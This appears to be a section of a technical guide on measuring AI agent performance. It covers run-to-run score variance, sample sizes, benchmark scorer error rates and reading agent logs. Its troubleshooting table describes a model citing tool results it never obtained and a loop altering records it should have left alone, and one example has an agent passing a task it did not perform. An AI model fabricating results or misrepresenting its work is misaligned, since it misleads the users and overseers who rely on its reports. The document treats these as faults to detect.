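An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on software repair tasks and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used to calculate it. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output least random. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54 percent of the variation in scores to differences between runs of the same configuration.

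Repeating tasks and averaging the results reduces this noise, but each extra run helps less. In an example by Miller where task difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per task cut the variance of the score by a third, and six cut it by five ninths. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which tasks were chosen. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the model's behavior and can make the overall score less certain.

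Repeated runs of a task don't count as new tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each task 13 times and found correction factors of 2.4 to 12.4. At a factor of 12.4, 13 runs of a task gave little more information than one. Yang and colleagues handled this by averaging three runs per task before comparing the sets of tools.

#### Deciding what would count as a result

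Making several comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. With two planned comparisons, such as code against direct calls and a reason against no reason, splitting the 5 percent false-alarm risk between them raises the number of tasks needed from 455 to about 550. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can correct for multiple comparisons and related tasks, and estimate how many tasks a test needs.

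Developers often want code because it is cheaper, and only need to know that it isn't much worse. They should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the margin of error rules out anything larger. A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test would often give that result even if code were clearly worse. If the two interfaces have equal success rates, but one succeeds where the other fails on 15 percent of tasks, ruling out a loss of 5 percentage points takes about 470 tasks, and ruling out a loss of 3 points takes about 1,300.

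Savings can be easier to establish. Yang and colleagues needed only 93 computation tasks to find a clear drop in Claude Code's costs.

### When the scorer is wrong

These calculations assume that the scorer is always right. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues tested this assumption in July 2026 by having three experts review the full record of each of 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the automatic scorer on 92 tasks (18.5 percent).

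| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final data and checks on the reply | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A language model checks the answer's claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Fixed rules for calls and data | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A language model judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

Reviewing took about 11 minutes of expert time per task, or less than four minutes per expert if all three read every record. The experts may therefore have made some mistakes. The audit also used only one model on each benchmark.

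Patel and colleagues, who used tasks from the Berkeley benchmark, attribute the 20 percent figure to scoring by a language model and say that their own fixed rules avoid the problem. But according to the audit, the Berkeley scorer also uses fixed rules, so they don't avoid it. The rate for Patel and colleagues' tasks could still be different, because they didn't use conversations with several turns, where many of the errors described in the audit occur.

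A scorer can fail a correct response or pass an incorrect one. In one task, a customer canceled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scorer required $1,628, which included canceled flights. In another, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the database hadn't changed and nothing in the scoring required the return. On τ²-Bench, eight wrong failures and three wrong passes partly offset each other, so the score was only about 4.5 points too low.

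#### What wrong verdicts do to a comparison

Even if the scorer treats both interfaces alike, its mistakes shrink the difference between them. If *a* is the share of real successes it fails and *b* is the share of real failures it passes, then:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − *a* − *b*)

If a grader rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 10 percent of incorrect ones, true scores of 80 and 85 percent are measured as 74 and 78 percent. The difference falls from 5 points to 4, and a test that gives each interface a separate set of tasks needs about 1,790 tasks per interface instead of 903.

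Mistakes that affect one interface more than the other are worse, because they can make the two seem to differ when they don't. For example, a scorer that expects a particular sequence of calls might fail a program that reaches the same result another way. Testing on more tasks wouldn't fix this.

Scores can also vary between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup on LiveMCPBench 23 times and got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, about what one would expect if each task independently had a 69 percent chance of success on every run. Some of the variation came from the agent and some from the judge, which wrote new criteria for each task on every run. The audit doesn't separate the two, but a developer could do so by scoring the same saved runs several times.

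Leaderboards also show many differences that are too small to detect reliably with the number of questions they use. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of models on one leaderboard and found 11 for which the test was too small to reliably detect the difference shown. These included every pair that differed by 2 points or less and none that differed by more than 5.

#### Checking the scorer by hand

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose scoring tool calls, task completion and the verified outcome separately. Their own benchmark first runs fixed checks on the data. A language model then judges only qualities such as how clearly the agent communicated, and it can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 95.5 percent of its 420 verdicts, and it had been too strict in all 19 they disagreed with. The tasks differed from those in the audit, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

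A developer should also check a sample of verdicts by hand. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), annotators reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had produced them or what the automatic judge had decided. They labeled the answers and whether each tool call was necessary. For an interface test, the sample should include passes and failures from every version. It's hard to hide the interface from a reviewer who reads the full record, but the reviewer can judge the final answer or data before reading it.

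### Reading the log

A test's log often shows what to fix, which a low score alone doesn't. In one of Rai's tests, a small model chose tools from a catalog of 2,000, and the agent could ask for more if the choice was wrong. With no limit on these requests, the agent averaged 223 seconds and 370,000 tokens per task and solved four of ten. Rai then had it retry in code, first searching the full catalog and then making at most two requests for more tools. That cut the averages to 16 seconds and 34,000 tokens, and the agent solved nine of the ten tasks. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model couldn't handle so many tools.

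| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | First remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax errors in scripts longer than one line | The model wrote a backslash and "n" instead of a line break | Accept the script as plain text, or repair it before running it |
| `KeyError: 0`, or the same count for every search | The model took a record for a list | Add a return-shape hint to the wrapper |
| An invalid JSON error while reading a tool's result | The tool returned its error message as ordinary text | Have the wrapper raise an error |
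| The model announces a call but never makes it | It can't move from free text to the call format | Remove the instruction to reason first, or ask for the call again |
| The reason appears after the code or the query | Software sorted the fields alphabetically | Rename the fields, then check the raw output |
| Dozens of calls with an identical reason | The model wrote the reason once, inside a loop | Log one reason per program |
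| Direct calls cover only part of a long list | The model omits calls when it has to make too many at once | Use a loop in code, or split the list over several turns |
| A correct answer with no tool call | The model answered from memory | Test with private or invented facts |
| The reply cites a tool result that isn't in the log | The model invented the result | Block replies that cite calls the software never ran |
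| A search program runs cleanly but gives a wrong answer | A filter matched the wrong text or dropped the right text | Print the snippets and let the model read them before the next step |
| Low scores with no reported errors, and many repeated searches | The search tool's rate limit | Look for limit messages in the results and run fewer tasks at once |
| Very long inputs before the work begins | The agent loads every tool description | Let it search for the descriptions it needs |
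| One failed program after another | Nothing limits the number of attempts | Cap programs, tokens and time for the whole task |
| A loop changes records it should have left alone | Empty or unexpected values passed the program's test | Return the list for review before changing anything |
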